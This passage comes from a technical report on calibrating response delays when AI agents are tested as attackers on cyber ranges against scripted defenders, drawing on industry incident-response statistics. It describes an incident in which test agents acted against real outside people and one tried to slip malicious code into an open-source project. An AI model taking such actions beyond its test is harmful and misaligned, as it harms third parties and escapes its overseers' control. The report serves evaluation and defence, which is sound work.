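| 2 hours | 5.3% | 11% | 13% |
| 4 hours | 37% | 35% | 33% |
| 8 hours | 90% | 66% | 55% |

When containment delays are short, using a fixed delay makes the defence look more effective than it is. An attack that usually takes five hours will rarely finish within one, so the attacker's best chance is an unusually slow response, which a fixed delay rules out. An exponential delay with a mean of one hour lasts more than three hours in 5% of runs, and many of the attacker's successes occur in those runs.

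When delays are long, the attacker succeeds more often against a fixed delay than against an exponential one with the same average. A fixed eight-hour delay gives the attacker eight hours in every run, which is usually more than it needs. With an exponential delay averaging eight hours, the defender responds within two hours in 22% of runs and within five in 46%. In this example, the two kinds of delay give the same success rate at an average of about 3.6 hours, but at eight hours the rate is 35 percentage points higher with the fixed delay. A tester who reports only the average delay omits the type of delay, which can affect the success rate as much as the model under test does.

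None of this requires many new runs. If undefended run $i$ finished $t_i$ hours after its alert, it would have succeeded with probability $e^{-t_i/m}$ against an exponentially distributed containment delay with a mean of $m$ hours. Averaging this probability over all the runs gives the success rate. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest Zero Energy run took 5.3 hours. If an alert had fired at the start, that run would always have finished before containment under a fixed eight-hour delay, but only 52% of the time under an exponential delay with the same mean. The median run, at 15.4 hours, would never have finished in time under the fixed delay but would have done so 15% of the time under the exponential one.

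Random delays make the results of a small number of defended runs depend more on luck. The tester can reduce this effect by choosing delays at evenly spaced percentiles of the distribution and using the same set for every model. For 12 runs and an exponential distribution averaging eight hours, the delays would range from about 20 minutes to 25 hours. The distribution's shape and average should be based on real incidents, if suitable data exist.

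### When the alert comes late or never

Suppose the alert fires when the attacker finishes the second stage, instead of at the start of the attack, and containment still follows after an average delay of two hours. The attacker then has three stages left. It succeeds with probability $1 - e^{-2}(1 + 2 + 2)$, or 32%, if the delay is fixed, and with probability $(2/3)^3$, or 30%, if the delay is exponential.

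If the alert never fires in a fifth of runs, the attacker wins all of those, given enough time. Its success rate is then $0.2 + 0.8P$, where $P$ is its chance of success when the alert does fire:

| When the alert fires | Fixed 2-hour delay | Exponential, 2-hour mean |
|---|---|---|
| At the start, in every run | 5.3% | 13% |
| After stage two, in every run | 32% | 30% |
| At the start, in 80% of runs | 24% | 31% |
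| After stage two, in 80% of runs | 46% | 44% |

With a fixed response delay, a late alert raises the attacker's success rate sixfold, even though the response is just as quick. Missing alerts also limit what a faster response can achieve. If alerts fire at the start of 80% of runs and never in the rest, cutting the fixed delay from two hours to one lowers the attacker's success rate from 24% to 20%, and even an instant response could not lower it further.

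A tester who sees a 24% success rate might therefore spend months speeding up a response that was already fast enough. Testers could tell whether the attacker succeeded because the detector missed it or because containment came too late by recording when the first genuine alert fired in each run and reporting separate success rates for runs with and without one.

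## What published incident data say about detection and containment times

To base a response delay on real incidents, a tester needs two times from each one: when the first alert fired and when containment took effect. Security companies publish new timings every year, but most of them measure something else. An intrusion that a company eventually deals with passes through five points:

1. Entry, when the attacker first gains access.
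2. First alert, when a security tool flags something the attacker has done.
3. Human attention, when somebody recognises that an intrusion is under way.
4. Containment, when the attacker can no longer act on the network.
5. Full removal, when the attacker has no way back in.

Dwell time, probably the best-known published figure, is the time from entry to "detection", which could mean either the alert or the moment somebody takes it seriously, which can be much later. The *2026 Unit 42 Global Incident Response Report* (Palo Alto Networks, 2026) draws on more than 750 major incidents that the company's response team investigated in over 50 countries. In many of them, the logs already contained the evidence during the attack, but staff had to piece it together from several unconnected systems. Dwell time therefore probably includes many hours in which a scripted defender with the right trigger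 could have acted.

### How quickly attackers move

The shortest published times measure the attacker's progress. CrowdStrike (2026), a security company, reports that criminal attackers had an average breakout time of 29 minutes in 2025. It calls this a 65% increase in speed from 2024, which implies an average of about 48 minutes that year. The fastest breakout took 27 seconds.

CrowdStrike defines breakout time as the time from initial access to the attacker's move to another system. An attacker who never gets past the first machine has no breakout time, so the average leaves out the intrusions that defenders contained earliest. It also doesn't measure how long the attacker then needs to reach anything valuable.

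Sophos' *Nowhere, man* (2026) covers 661 cases that the security company handled between November 2024 and October 2025. Attackers took a median of 3.4 hours to go after Active Directory, the Windows service that manages a company's accounts and access rights. The median a year earlier was 11 hours (Sophos, 2025).

Published times from entry to data theft vary widely. Palo Alto Networks gives 72 minutes, while Sophos gives 78.8 hours, about 66 times as long. Most of the gap probably comes from which attacks each company counted. Palo Alto Networks says its figure describes "the fastest cases", and *The Machine-Speed Mandate* (Sivesind, 2026) specifies that these are the fastest 25% of intrusions. The fastest 25% took 285 minutes the year before. Sophos describes a typical case, and the 2025 edition of its report gave a median of 73 hours for the same interval.

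Both figures could be right even for the same companies, because a quarter of thefts could take little over an hour while half take more than three days. A tester who used either figure alone as the attacker's speed would miss this spread.

Some criminal groups specialise in breaking in and then pass their access to another group. The *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) from Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, found that the median time from entry to this hand-off fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025.

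The 22-second figure measures when the second group has access, not the speed of the attack. That group may not use the access until much later. In one 2025 case described in Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* (2026), about 70 minutes passed between the infection and the second group's first hands-on activity. Hand-offs occurred in only 9% of Mandiant's investigations that year.

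### Dwell time

Mandiant reported that median dwell time rose from 11 days in 2024 to 14 days in 2025. Dwell time depended heavily on who noticed the attacker. Organisations that found the intrusion themselves took about nine days, according to Help Net Security, while those told by an outsider had a median of 25 days.

Dwell time also depended on what the attacker wanted. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) describes a clear divergence between criminals who want immediate results and spies who want to stay hidden as long as possible. Espionage cases had a median dwell time of 122 days, as did cases of North Korean IT workers, who get jobs at foreign companies under false identities. Those workers are a poor model for an AI attacker on a cyber range, because their employers gave them access.

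Sophos reports a much shorter median of three days. The median was two days for customers who pay Sophos to monitor their networks continuously and five days for organisations that called in its incident-response team. The monitored customers supplied 69% of the cases, which lowers the overall median.

The mix also affects comparisons over time. Sophos' *It Takes Less Than a Day for Attackers to Reach Active Directory* (2023) gave a median of eight days for the first half of 2023. That figure covered only incident-response cases, so it is fairer to compare it with the later figure of five days than with the one of three days.

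Even a real fall in dwell time doesn't necessarily mean that defenders have improved, because dwell time also ends when attackers reveal themselves, as ransomware gangs usually do when they demand payment. In Mandiant's ransomware cases, 44% of victims first learned of the intrusion from the attacker, compared with 14% across all its cases. If gangs demanded payment two days sooner, their victims' dwell times would fall by two days even if defenders were no faster at detecting intrusions. Sophos attributes the recent decrease in its own figures to both attackers and defenders.

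Detection often comes too late to stop data theft. In Sophos' cases, theft typically came 1.87 hours before detection, so a defender that responded instantly to the same evidence would still have lost the data. The figure can't show how often early detection prevented theft, because it only covers cases where data was stolen.

Investigators may also misjudge when an intrusion began. Mandiant found that intrusions involving the stealthy BRICKSTORM program lasted 393 days on average, while organisations typically keep logs for 90 days. Sophos saw firewalls that kept logs for only seven days, or in some cases 24 hours. If the record of the initial entry is gone, investigators may have to date the intrusion from the oldest trace they can find, which makes the dwell time look too short.

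Even the shortest of these medians, Sophos' two days for monitored customers, is longer than either Astra model's median run on Zero Energy. A company might still have noticed these agents before they finished. The published dwell times come almost entirely from human attackers, who may work for an hour and then leave the network alone for a day. An agent that works without a break could set off in one afternoon the alerts that a person would spread over a week.

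The 2026 reports can't answer this question because they mostly describe 2025. Sophos' responders verified only one use of generative AI by an attacker in that year's cases, a deepfake video that the intended victim reported. Mandiant said it did not consider 2025 the year when breaches were the direct result of AI.

### From detection to containment

IBM's annual study is the main published source for containment times. In the latest edition, organisations took an average of 183 days to identify a breach and another 64 to contain it, according to SecureWorld's *2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026). The study covered 602 organisations with incidents between March 2025 and February 2026, according to the law firm Alston & Bird (2026). *Ten Takeaways from IBM's 2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026), by the law firm Baker Donelson, notes that the total of 247 days was the first increase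 after five years of improvement.

IBM's 183 days is a mean and Mandiant's 14 days is a median, so a few very long intrusions could produce the whole gap, although the two sources also cover different kinds of incident. For example, if five companies discover intrusions after 1, 5, 14, 60 and 835 days, the median is 14 days and the mean is 183. The 64-day containment figure could also come from widely spread times, such as nine breaches contained in one day each and a tenth that took 631 days.

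IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025* (2025) describes methods in the previous year's study that make the containment figure even harder to use. Researchers collected times through 3,470 interviews at 600 organisations with people such as executives, finance managers and IT staff, not from security logs. They excluded very small and very large breaches, keeping those that exposed between 2,960 and 113,620 records. IBM warns that the sample was not scientific, so nobody can calculate margins of error from it, and that some answers may have been inaccurate.

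Only 51% of the breaches in that edition were malicious. Human error caused 26% and IT failures 23%, so nearly half the sample had no attacker to contain. The containment times hardly reflect the difference:

| Cause of the breach | Mean days to identify | Mean days to contain |
|---|---|---|
| Supply-chain compromise | 196 | 71 |
| Exploited software flaw | 180 | 65 |
| Stolen credentials | 186 | 60 |
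| Mistake by an employee | 162 | 51 |
| System error | 167 | 49 |

Containment took an average of 51 days for employee mistakes and 60 days for intruders with stolen passwords. Undoing a mistake should take much less time than expelling an intruder, so the gap is surprisingly small. One explanation is that the people interviewed counted much of their investigation and repair work as containment. If so, a tester can learn very little from the newest edition's 64-day figure about how quickly companies isolate machines.

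Who discovered the breach made more difference to containment time. Containment took 52 days when an organisation's own security team found the breach and about 75 when the attacker announced it. The 2025 report is also inconsistent about how the time for internal teams changed. According to its text, they contained breaches two days faster than the year before, but its chart shows an increase from 50 days to 52.

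IBM's figures on automation call for similar caution, because the averages can't show whether automatic isolation speeds up containment. In IBM's *India Records its Highest Average Cost of a Data Breach 2026* (2026), organisations that used AI or automation extensively in their security operations took 175 days to identify a breach, compared with 236 for those that used none. But the heavy users took longer to contain it, at 81 days compared with 75. Automated tools may find more complicated breaches, or larger companies may buy more automation and have more to clean up.

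Half of the breached organisations worldwide had deployed AI agents for threat hunting, response and containment, according to IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026). A tool that cuts off a machine in seconds would have little visible effect on an average of 64 days, which may also include weeks of investigation.

### After containment

Full removal is even harder to time. In 2025, 35% of the organisations IBM asked said they had fully recovered, and 76% of those had needed more than 100 days. But IBM's definition of recovery includes paying fines and winning back customers' confidence, so an attacker could have lost all access months earlier.

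The attacker could also keep its access after the organisation thinks the incident is over. Sophos' 2025 edition describes an organisation that suffered three breaches. Nine days after the organisation closed the second incident, ransomware spread through its whole network. The attacker came in through an account that the organisation had known was compromised for over a year but had not reset, because the business depended on it. A database would probably record the second breach as resolved, and a tester who used the closing date would treat the attacker as removed when it could still log in.

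In one case from the 2026 edition, a company delayed resetting stolen accounts, and nearly a week after the first theft the attacker was still using an open session to send fraudulent emails to staff. The attack affected over a fifth of the company's employees in some way before Sophos' monitoring team stopped it.

### The AISI incident of July 2026

AISI has published the times of the alert, the human response and the halt for one incident in which AI agents were the attackers. Its *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs that tested seven models on two cyber ranges. The agents had open internet access, and in 10 runs they acted against real people and organisations outside the range. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project.

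The agent's actions took place between July 25 and July 28. On the morning of July 28, AISI's security monitoring flagged unusual data transfers leaving one of the test systems. The evaluation team began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes. Within an hour of the alert, staff had ended all the evaluation runs and isolated the relevant machines.

The activity therefore went unnoticed for between two and three and a half days, depending on the hour it began, and the response took at most one hour. Even an instant response to that alert would have shortened the episode by no more than about 2%. An earlier alert could have shortened it much more. AISI says that general security monitoring detected the transfers, and that dedicated real-time monitoring of the evaluation could have flagged or blocked the behaviour sooner.

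An hour is a fast response, but AISI was running the agents itself, so it could stop them by ending its own test. A company under attack can isolate its machines, but it can't switch off a model someone else is running. AISI also didn't have to find an intruder in its internal systems, because the agents never tried to break into them.

Stopping the runs did not undo everything the agents had done. One agent had left messages, accounts and other material on the code-sharing site GitHub, and later agents in the test had found and reused some of it. AISI worked with GitHub to remove what remained and spent the following hours and days reviewing all 122 runs. As far as AISI's investigation has found, nobody came to harm, mainly because the open-source project's maintainer had spotted the malicious code and refused it, rather than because of AISI's response.

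The timing may have helped too. July 25 was a Saturday and the alert came on a Tuesday morning, when staff were likely to be at work. Sophos found that 88% of ransomware attacks began encrypting files outside business hours, and 79% of data thefts happened then. If business hours are 8am to 6pm on weekdays, about 70% of the week falls outside them, so the thefts were only slightly more common at those times than chance would predict. The preference for night is clearer in the start times of attacks. Sophos found that 37% of attacks started between 11pm and 3am, which is a sixth of the day. A response time measured on a weekday morning could therefore be too optimistic for the attacks a company is most likely to face.

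### The main figures together

The rows are in order of the point where each clock starts:

| Source | Clock starts | Clock stops | Newest figure | Type | Incidents covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike | Entry | Move to another machine | 29 minutes | Mean | Criminal intrusions, 2025 |
| Palo Alto Networks | Entry | Data theft | 72 minutes | Fastest quarter | Over 750 major incidents |
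| Sophos | Entry | Attempt on Active Directory | 3.4 hours | Median | 661 cases, mostly smaller companies |
| Sophos | Entry | Data theft | 78.8 hours | Probably median | Thefts among the same cases |
| Sophos | Entry | Detection | 3 days | Median | The same 661 cases |
| Mandiant | Entry | Detection | 14 days | Median | Targeted attacks, 2025 |
| IBM, via SecureWorld | Start of breach | Identification | 183 days | Mean | 602 organisations |
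| AISI | First harmful action | Alert | About 2 to 3.5 days | Single case | Its own test agents |
| AISI | Alert | Runs stopped, machines isolated | Under 1 hour | Single case | Its own test agents |
| IBM, via SecureWorld | Identification | Containment | 64 days | Mean | 602 organisations |

Only the last two rows cover containment, and they differ by a factor of more than 1,500. A tester could cite IBM's figure to support a weak defender or AISI's to support a strong one, but neither figure measures how long an ordinary company takes to isolate a machine after an alert.

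Subtracting one row from another doesn't give the missing interval either. Mandiant and CrowdStrike studied different intrusions, so Mandiant's 14 days minus CrowdStrike's 29 minutes is not the typical time between an attacker's first move and its discovery. Even within one source, the difference between two medians can differ from the median gap. Suppose three attacks reach Active Directory after 1, 3 and 20 hours, and defenders detect them after 30, 72 and 24 hours. The medians are 3 and 30 hours, a difference of 27 hours, but the actual gaps are 29, 69 and 4 hours, with a median of 29.

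### Whose incidents the reports leave out

Most of these figures come from companies that sell detection or response services, and they describe those companies' own cases. Chapman (2026), in *Stay Ahead of Ransomware*, an article for the security training organisation SANS, cautions that such trends may not match what any one organisation or industry experiences. The figures need care partly because a company that sells fast responses benefits when attackers look fast, but probably more because of which cases they include.

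Organisations usually call in outside responders for serious problems. If security software isolates a laptop five minutes after an alert and the attacker never returns, the organisation has little reason to call anyone. Responders' caseloads therefore probably omit many of the quickest successful containments. They also omit undiscovered intrusions, which would have the longest dwell times. These omissions distort a median less than a mean, but even a full distribution of the recorded times would be misleading about how often containment works.

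The reports also cover different kinds of organisation. In Sophos' data, 84% of the organisations had fewer than 1,000 employees, and 56% had 250 or fewer. Companies that small may have nobody watching their alerts at night. IBM, by contrast, thinks its sample leans towards organisations with more mature privacy or security programmes. A range modelled on a bank should therefore take its response times from a different report than one modelled on a small manufacturer.

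### Records of individual incidents

Case-by-case records could solve some of these problems by letting a tester look at the whole spread of times, leave out breaches with no attacker and choose companies like the one the range imitates. Sophos first released a public version of its case data with the 2025 edition, which covered 413 cases, and released another in 2026, covering 661. It removed further details from the public files to protect customers.

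Its analysts standardised each case across 52 fields and asked the lead investigators about unclear entries, so the timings should be more reliable than executives' recollections. But the reports based on these cases mostly cover entry, the attacker's progress and detection, and give no typical time for containment.

The VERIS Community Database collects publicly reported incidents from many organisations and codes them in a standard format. The format has separate fields for time to discovery and time to containment, with units from seconds to years, so the database could in principle supply the missing interval. But coders can fill in those fields only when a public account gives the times, and breach notices often omit them.

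Washington State law requires an organisation to notify the Attorney General when a breach affects more than 500 residents, and to include the dates of the breach and its discovery if it knows them. Dates are useful for studying intrusions that last for months, but they are too coarse to measure a response that takes hours. Containing an attack in ten minutes and containing it between 9am and 5pm would both count as a response time of zero days.

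Blank fields can also bias the result. A company that responded within 20 minutes has good reason to publish the time, while one that took three weeks may prefer to say only that the incident was contained. If ten organisations out of a hundred give a containment time and their median is one hour, the median for all hundred could be much longer. A tester who uses such records should report both the median and the number of cases that gave a containment time.

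## Turning incident data into a response delay

A tester with good records of containment times still has to turn them into a setting for the script. Using the average as a fixed delay, the obvious choice, can give a completely wrong success rate.

If a company's delays from alert to containment follow a lognormal distribution, their logarithms follow a bell curve, and most delays are short while a few are very long. With a median of one hour and a log standard deviation (the standard deviation of the natural logarithms) of 2, about two thirds of delays fall between 8 minutes and 7.4 hours. The longest delays pull the mean up to $e^{2^2/2}$, or 7.4 hours.

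Suppose an attack needs exactly five hours after the alert, and containment stops it completely. The attack succeeds only if the delay is longer than five hours, which has probability

$$P = 1-\Phi\left(\frac{\ln 5}{2}\right) = 21\%$$

where $\Phi$ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a value. The tester's choice of delay then decides the result:

| Delay the script uses | Attacks that succeed |
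|---|---|
| Median, 1 hour | 0% |
| Mean, 7.4 hours | 100% |
| A new draw from the distribution for each run | 21% |

No fixed delay could give 21%, because every attack takes the same time and would either always beat the delay or never beat it.

The mean is also very hard to estimate. In this example, delays over five hours make up 88% of the total time, so the mean depends mostly on how many of them the sample includes. With 50 incidents, the standard error is about as large as the mean, and reducing it to 10% of the mean would take more than 5,000 incidents. Surfing Complexity's *MTTR* (2024) makes a similar point about outages whose durations follow a power law, where a few long ones can account for most of the total. Davidovič's Google report, *Incident Metrics in SRE*, used simulated outages to show that mean recovery times are a poor basis for decisions.

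### How long the tails are in practice

The closest match to a scripted defender's response delay comes from *How Good is Your Data?* (Grispos, Glisson and Storer, 2019), which examined 188 investigation records at one Fortune 500 financial organisation based in the UK. Only 52 had enough information to calculate the time from the first report of an incident to the first action against it. That time ranged from 2 to 325 minutes, with a mean of 56. The team acted within 30 minutes in about 60% of cases and within two hours in 90%.

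Those two percentages are enough to fit a lognormal distribution. If $\mu$ is the mean of the logarithms and $\sigma$ their standard deviation, then

$$\ln 30 = \mu + 0.253\,\sigma \qquad\text{and}\qquad \ln 120 = \mu + 1.282\,\sigma$$

which gives a log standard deviation of 1.35 and a median of 21 minutes. The fit predicts a mean of 53 minutes, close to the real 56, and about one delay in 52 longer than five hours. The longest real delay was 5 hours 25 minutes.

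Public breach records suggest a longer tail, although the times they record are unreliable. Farhang and Grossklags (2017), in *When to Invest in Security?*, found exact containment times for only 59 of 1,795 malware and hacking incidents in the VERIS Community Database. The database defines containment time as starting when the attacker first compromises a system, yet in 15 of the 34 incidents they list with both discovery and containment times, the containment time is shorter. In one, the organisation supposedly discovered the breach after six years and contained it after two days. Farhang and Grossklags think that many of the people reporting incidents counted only recovery time.

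The two readings agree when discovery is almost immediate, as it was in 14 of the listed incidents. Containment times for those 14 run from one hour to two months, with a median of 8.5 hours, a mean of nearly seven days and a log standard deviation of about 2.3. Incidents that someone notices within minutes are probably unusually obvious, so this small group can't represent intrusions in general.

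Much larger samples exist for phishing sites, the fake web pages that criminals use to steal passwords. Moore and Clayton (2007), in *Examining the Impact of Website Take-down on Phishing*, found that removal times fitted a lognormal distribution well. Lee, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *7 Days Later*, followed 286,237 phishing addresses after someone had reported them and found an even wider gap between mean and median:

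| Data | Median | Mean | Log standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grispos and colleagues, first action | 21 minutes (fitted) | 56 minutes | 1.35 |
| Farhang and Grossklags, 14 incidents discovered quickly | 8.5 hours | 6.9 days | 2.31 |
| Moore and Clayton, phishing sites | 20 hours | 62 hours | 1.50 |
| Lee and colleagues, phishing sites | 5.5 hours | 54 hours | 2.14 |

The last two log standard deviations are calculated from the mean and median, assuming a lognormal distribution. Removing a phishing site usually depends on an outside hosting company, and criminals sometimes abandon their sites, so removal times are a poor guide to how long a company takes to isolate its own machine. The long tail may apply better to isolation times, because long tails seem common whenever people have to respond to something. *Are human interactivity times lognormal? (2016)* lists a log standard deviation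 of 2.1 for the time people take to forward an email.

A log standard deviation of 2 is therefore plausible, though higher than the one figure from a company's own response team. This difference matters less than whether the delay is fixed or random. An attack that needs five times the median delay succeeds 12% of the time with a log standard deviation of 1.35, 21% with 2 and 24% with 2.3.

### From records to a delay for each run

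The financial organisation's data can show how a calibration would work:

1. **Choose an organisation to imitate.** Here it is a large financial company with its own response team. A range that imitates a small manufacturer needs other data.
2. **Match the clocks.** The rule's delay runs from an alert to completed isolation, while the records run from a report to the first action. The tester has to add any wait before the report. If isolation takes two minutes on the range, the script should issue the command two minutes before the drawn delay ends.
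3. **Fit a distribution.** The median is 21 minutes and the log standard deviation 1.35.
4. **Draw a delay for each run.** Every model should face the same set of delays.
5. **Repeat with faster and slower versions.** If the median could be wrong by a factor of three either way, an attack that needs five hours succeeds 0.3%, 2.5% or 13% of the time.

A single smooth curve won't always fit the data. *Correcting for Reporting Delays in Cyber Incidents (2022)* found two peaks in its data, possibly because organisations discover some incidents almost immediately and others much later. Containment times could also have two peaks. For example, a company's software might isolate 80% of machines within five minutes, while the other 20% wait ten hours for staff to arrive. A lognormal curve fitted to the mean and spread of the logarithms of these delays would put only 5% of them above five hours, when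 the true share is 20%. With a few hundred good records, the tester can draw directly from the recorded delays instead of fitting a curve.

Twelve runs are also too few to represent the rare long delays in a thin tail. Twelve evenly spaced draws from the financial organisation's distribution would range from 2 minutes to 3.7 hours, so none would be long enough for a five-hour attack to finish. If containment stops the attack completely, the tester can instead calculate the chance that each undefended run would finish before the delay ends, as with exponential delays. Otherwise, the tester can run more tests with long delays and give them less weight in the average.

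### Incidents and responses missing from the records

Incident records omit undiscovered intrusions, but this matters less for the response delay than for dwell time, because the delay starts only when an alert fires. Missed intrusions belong in the share of runs without an alert, which testers can measure in the range.

Alerts that fire but get no response belong in the delay distribution as infinite delays. *Generative AI and Security Operations Center Productivity* (Bono, Grana and Xu, 2024) cites an estimate that as many as 67% of security incidents go unresolved. Many of these are probably minor or false alarms, so the share for serious alerts should be much lower. But if even 10% of serious alerts got no response, the success rate in the lognormal example would rise from 21% to 29%.

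Records can also leave out the shortest or longest cases. If a responder's files omitted every containment that took less than an hour, the success rate in the same example would rise to 42%. Bono and colleagues studied 95,522 incidents recorded by Microsoft's security software and found that resolution times were roughly lognormal, but they kept only those resolved within 12 hours. This limit was reasonable for measuring the effect of an AI tool, since shift changes and new priorities can prolong a case, but a tester needs those prolonged cases. With a 12-hour limit, the success rate in the example would fall to 12%.

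Lee and colleagues saw a similar selection effect among phishing sites. Google's blocklist caught only 18% of them, and the ones it caught tended to last longer. A detector has more chances to find a site that stays up for a week than one that disappears in an hour.

The best remedy for filtered incident data is a company's full alert log, including the routine cases that software closed in minutes. The tester should keep cases that are still open when the data end and record their durations as minimums, which standard survival analysis can handle. If the tester has only filtered records, the slow and fast versions of the scripted defender should cover the response times that the filter may have removed.

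Breach-level times can't be corrected this way because they measure a different task. In the financial organisation's records, closing an incident took nearly 12 days on average, about 300 times as long as the first response. Bono and colleagues' start and end points are both unsuitable for a scripted defender. Their timing starts when an analyst opens the incident, so it omits the wait before that, and it stops when the analyst marks it as resolved, which may be long after isolation. Security software often logs the times of the alert and the isolation command, which are more suitable.

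### Severity, office hours and workload

Farhang and Grossklags use a February 2014 hijacking to introduce reaction time. The co-pilot of an Ethiopian Airlines flight hijacked the plane and took it to Geneva, where it landed at 6:02am. The Swiss Air Force could not send an escort because it did not operate before 8am on weekdays. Many companies' security teams keep similar hours.

Suppose a company contains every serious alert within an hour of a staff member seeing it, but has staff only from 8am to 6pm on weekdays. An alert at 6pm on a Friday can take 63 hours to contain. If alerts come at random times, 58% of the delays are longer than five hours, even though the company could truthfully report a one-hour response during working hours. The tester should give each run a simulated starting day and time and calculate the delay from them. Choosing the start at random probably favors the defender,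 since criminals prefer nights and weekends.

If the records include severity, the tester can use a separate delay distribution for each level. Workload is harder to account for. *SherAgent (2026)*, which presents an AI system for investigating attacks, reports that human analysts need 10 to 20 minutes to investigate one high-severity alert, and that its security centre gets hundreds of alerts needing investigation each day. At 15 minutes each, 200 alerts would take 50 hours of work, so an alert may wait in the queue much longer than it takes to investigate.

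*Two Can Play That Game (2018)* simulates such a queue. The queue normally holds about 1,175 alerts, and an alert takes an hour on average. Analysts spend 80% of their time on alerts and can add the other 20% in a crisis. If new alerts rose by half and analysts used all of that extra time, the average would still grow to about 2.4 hours by the end of an eight-hour shift.

Large incidents cause the same problem. Kuypers and Maillart (2016), in *Designing Organizations for Cyber Security Resilience*, studied 60,767 incidents at a US organisation and found that the largest 100 took up 25% of all the staff hours. Staff hours measure work, not elapsed time, so they can't be used as delays, but they show how one incident could hold up the response to the next. A tester could include some runs in which the defender is already busy and every delay is, say, three times as long.

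### Faster attackers and linked actions

Past attackers were mostly human and often slower than current AI agents, which is a stronger objection to using old dwell times than to using old response delays. Once an alert has fired, the time a company needs to read it and isolate a machine depends mainly on the company. The range test measures the attacker's speed separately. If a faster model needs 2.5 hours after the alert instead of five, its success rate in the lognormal example rises from 21% to 32% with the same delays.

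The response delay isn't fully separate from the attacker's behavior. An agent that sets off 40 serious alerts in an hour might get attention sooner than a person who sets off two, or the extra alerts might clog the queue and slow the response. Records of human attackers can't show which is more likely, so the tester should try both a shorter and a longer delay.

Defenders are getting faster too. The financial organisation's records date from 2013 or earlier, so a script based on them would imitate a company of that time. Bono and colleagues found that in the third month after adopting Microsoft's AI security assistant, organisations resolved incidents 30% faster than similar organisations without it. The organisations chose whether to adopt it, and the first two months showed no significant difference, so the tool may not have caused the whole improvement. Cutting every delay in the lognormal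 example by 30% would lower the attacker's success rate from 21% to 16%.

A script that takes several actions can use a separate random delay for each one or a single random delay for all of them. On a night when nobody is watching, every action will be late, and a shared delay reproduces this. Suppose the defender has to isolate three machines, and the attacker succeeds if it keeps any one of them for five hours. The attacker succeeds 51% of the time with separate delays and 21% of the time with a shared delay. If it needs all three machines, its success rate is about 1% with separate delays and still 21% with a shared delay.

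Real delays are probably somewhere in between. The tester can draw them from

$$\ln D_{ij} = \mu + u_i + e_{ij}$$

where $D_{ij}$ is the delay for action $j$ in run $i$, $u_i$ is a random amount that all actions in the run share, and $e_{ij}$ varies from one action to the next. Records with several timed actions per incident would show how large each part should be. Without them, the tester can run the two extremes.

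### Alternatives to incident data

Few testers will have a company's full alert log, so one alternative is to ask security staff how long they spend on alerts. *Quantifiable & Comparable Evaluations of Cyber Defensive Capabilities (2019)* reports from such conversations that first-level analysts spend about 10 minutes on an alert and second-level analysts up to two hours, while third-level time is "potentially unbounded". Testers cannot fit a curve to that last answer. *From Hype to ROI (2026)*, an economic model of AI in security work, uses practitioners' experience to assign 10, 30 and 60 minutes of effort to low-, medium- and high-severity alerts, then treats those values as uncertain in its simulations.

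Both sources describe effort, but a tester should ask experts how much time passes before containment. Asking directly about slow cases also helps. Two experts might agree on a median of 30 minutes, while one thinks a tenth of responses take over four hours and the other thinks a tenth take over eight. A five-hour attack would then succeed 8% of the time by the first estimate and 14% by the second. A tester can use expert estimates to argue that a delay is plausible, but not that it is typical.

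Exercises with human defenders give exact times for the right interval. They can support a claim about how a particular team responded under particular conditions, but staff who expect an attack will probably respond faster than usual, and a few exercises won't show how long the slowest responses take. Testers shouldn't mix in times from AI defenders. One AI defender in *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* detected the attack at 32 minutes and fully contained it at 48, but those times are little help in estimating how fast a human night shift would respond.

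Companies also set their own targets. In TaoSecurity's *Is an Alert Review Time of Less than Five Hours Enough?* (2015), the former head of incident response at General Electric recalls that the company's chief information officer demanded that critical alerts be mitigated within an hour of discovery. The post also cites a survey of more than 500 large companies, 75% of which said they reviewed critical alerts in under five hours, though review is only the start of a response. CrowdStrike promotes a "1-10-60" rule, which allows one minute to detect an intrusion, ten to investigate it and 60 to deal with it. According to TechTarget, CrowdStrike's own survey found that containment took an average of 31 hours after detection and investigation. A scripted defender with a fixed delay would therefore stop a five-hour attack if the delay were set to CrowdStrike's target, but would act too late if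 it were set to the survey average.

Some targets apply to only a percentage of incidents. GitLab's *Incident Metrics* sets a goal of mitigating more than 80% of the software company's most serious service incidents within 30 minutes. A company could meet that target whether almost none or nearly 20% of its delays exceeded five hours. Targets are useful for asking whether an attack would succeed against a company that meets them, but they don't show how often companies do.

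The last option is to vary the delay from zero to infinity without claiming that any value is realistic. This produces a curve of success rate against delay, which can justify statements such as "this model succeeds in half its runs if containment takes 15 hours". If containment is complete, testers can compute the curve from the finishing times of the undefended runs. Otherwise, they could run defended tests at, for example, 0 minutes, 10 minutes, 1 hour, 5 hours and 24 hours.

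A sweep is the best main result for most range tests, because it doesn't depend on weak incident data and readers can apply their own delays to it. For example, if an alert came at the start of each Zero Energy run and complete containment followed after the delays in the lognormal example, GPT-6.2 Astra's success rate would fall from 100% to between about 6% and 14%, depending on finishing times other than the fastest and the median. A calibrated distribution can then supply a second result for one kind of company.

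### What to publish about the timings

A reader should be able to rebuild the delays from the test report. For the worked calibration, a sufficient entry might look like this:

```
CLOCK:       high-severity alert to completed isolation
IMITATES:    large financial company with its own response team
SOURCE:      52 incidents at one company, 2013 or earlier;
             136 other records gave no response time
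MISMATCH:    source clock runs from report to first action;
             no allowance for the wait before the report
DELAYS:      lognormal, median 21 minutes, log SD 1.35;
             same 12 draws for every model, all listed
ALSO RUN:    medians of 7 and 63 minutes
NO RESPONSE: 0% of alerts (assumed)
START TIME:  not modelled
ACTIONS:     one shared delay per run
FIXED ON:    date, before the first defended run
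```

The "assumed" and "not modelled" entries are as important as the numbers because they let readers correct the result for different assumptions, such as a tenth of alerts going unanswered. The date matters because a tester who tries several delays and publishes only one can get almost any success rate. If the timings changed after the first defended run, the report should also give the old ones and their results.

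## What tests with defenders have measured

Several research groups have tested attackers against active defenders, ranging from short fixed scripts to language models that choose every action. The experiments below show that a response can slow or stop an attack. None of them varied the response time on its own, so they give only indirect evidence about how much the effect depends on timing.

### Perry: what decoys and restores each achieved

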